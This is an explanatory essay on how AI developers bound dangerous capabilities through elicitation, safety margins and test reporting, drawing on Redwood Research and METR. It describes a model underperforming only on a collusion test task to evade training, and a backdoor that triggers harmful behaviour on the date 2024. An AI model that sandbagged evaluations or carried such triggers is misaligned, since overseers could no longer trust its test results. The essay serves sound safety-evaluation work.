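Tests with novices and experts measure what people could get out of a model. A developer also has to consider what the model might do in ordinary use that it never did in a test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, treats these as two separate measurements, each meant to set an upper limit on performance.

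Human-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, fine-tuning or otherwise modifying the model. A red team, a group of testers, plays the adversary. The limit is valid if the red team is at least as capable as the people it represents. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely lone terrorists.

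A capability limit found in testing also depends on the conditions of use staying the same. It may no longer apply when someone publishes a better fine-tuning method. A developer that keeps the model secure on its own servers can repeat the test as methods improve, but once the parameters are public, no red team can represent everyone who might work on the model.

Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates an upper limit on the dangerous behaviour that something in the model's real inputs might unlock. The developer tests a substitute that should be at least as dangerous as the real model might be. For example, the developer can prompt a version of the model trained to help with every request. This assumes that the developer has identified the reasons the model might underperform, that the training removed most of them, and that the rest are unlikely.

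Another option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The developer then assumes that a model that would underperform in the final test would also underperform during training, that training penalises underperformance, and that the penalty removes it. Redwood Research gives an example where the first assumption fails. A developer randomly splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and collusion is one of the test tasks. A model that underperforms only on collusion would never underperform during training, so training could not correct it.

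A red team standing in for human users can teach the model any capability those users could teach it, but in generalization-bounding elicitation, the same teaching can produce an upper limit too high to guide a decision. Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn through direct training to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Evaluators would learn very little from that success about whether GPT-2 could have evaded a safety test before the training. They can make the training tasks less similar to the test tasks, but this raises the chance that a model underperforms only on the test.

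Fine-tuning can also set the limit too low. If the training examples come from people, the model may learn to imitate human methods that suit it poorly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents worked differently from the human participants, checking their scores about eight times as often.

### A safety margin for later improvements

A model may improve after the test, through better prompts, software or training. METR therefore proposes that evaluators adjust the measured score by a safety margin that allows for plausible improvements, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The size of the margin depends on the decision, such as whether to publish the model's parameters.

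METR roughly estimated such improvements using GPT-4, now an old model, on 195 tasks. OpenAI's own post-training had raised the success rate from about 5 percent to 30 percent. METR's better prompts, tools and method of choosing actions raised it to 38 percent, a gain too small to be statistically significant. This suggests that evaluators should start from a competently trained model, but it does not show that 8 points was the most that could be gained. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it expected substantial room for further improvement.

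Assisted scores could help evaluators decide how large the margin should be. METR's protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, adds up the model's average success rate at each level to get a total $L$, and converts it into a time horizon of $4^L$ minutes. It considered a horizon below one hour unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. (Today's leading models are well past that, but the calculation still works as an illustration.)

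Suppose a model reaches $L = 2.5$, a horizon of 32 minutes, after ordinary elicitation. It reaches 3.0, or 64 minutes, with general advice that suits every task, and 3.5, or 128 minutes, with a procedure written for each task. The margin should include the gain from general advice, because the next version of the supporting software could easily supply that advice. This gain alone takes the model past one hour. The gain from the procedures depends on somebody who knows each task, so the margin should include it only if later users or tools could plausibly supply such procedures.

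It is uncertain how well gains from hints predict gains from later improvements. Evaluators could test this by rerunning the same tasks on the model when better tools are available. METR (2024) recommends a similar check, in which another team tries to beat the original score and evaluators compare their projections with later performance.

Current frameworks allow for the possibility that models will improve after testing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google's testers aim to add software and computing time to estimate what people will build with the model. Google notes that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than its own testers do. The exception is AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so its own progress in speeding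 up that research can count as evidence. The EU's code of practice uses risk tiers with built-in safety margins, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A developer can also act before it is sure. OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. In the weeks before September 1, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, and by that date it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

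### What a report of an assisted test must state

Safety frameworks leave evaluators a lot of discretion over help. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on elicitation in seven companies' policies, compared with twelve that covered accountability. Readers therefore depend on the report of each test, which should state:

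- the exact help, including the full text of hints, examples and replies, any training, and when the model received each;
- who gave the help, whether they had seen the solution or the model's earlier attempts, and how many possible hints they chose from;
- the unaided score on the same tasks, with the same tools and the same number of attempts;
- the control conditions and their results, including the score of any human participants working without the model;
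- the number of attempts in each condition, any runs left out, and who or what picked the successful one.

Evaluators should also report how they decided when to stop. METR's protocol lets them repeat a test until they are 95 percent confident that the model is below a threshold, but only with a statistical correction for stopping early. Otherwise they have to treat the model as above it.

The exact help given to a model in a test may be too dangerous to publish. In that case, an evaluator could publish the type and number of hints and let a reviewer read their full text. This approach would be similar to Anthropic's policy for its own risk reports, in which the company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and, in some circumstances, to giving outside reviewers a nearly complete copy.

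An adequate entry can be short. Suppose a report states that a model tried each of 40 mathematics problems ten times, and was right 2 percent of the time unaided and 30 percent with a hint. A mathematician who had read the solutions chose each hint from a list of 32 methods. With hints picked at random from the same list, the model was right 5 percent of the time. Nobody replied to the model during its attempts, and a program scored every answer. A reader can tell from these details that the choice of method mattered, and that a user who can check answers could try all 32 methods instead of relying on the mathematician.
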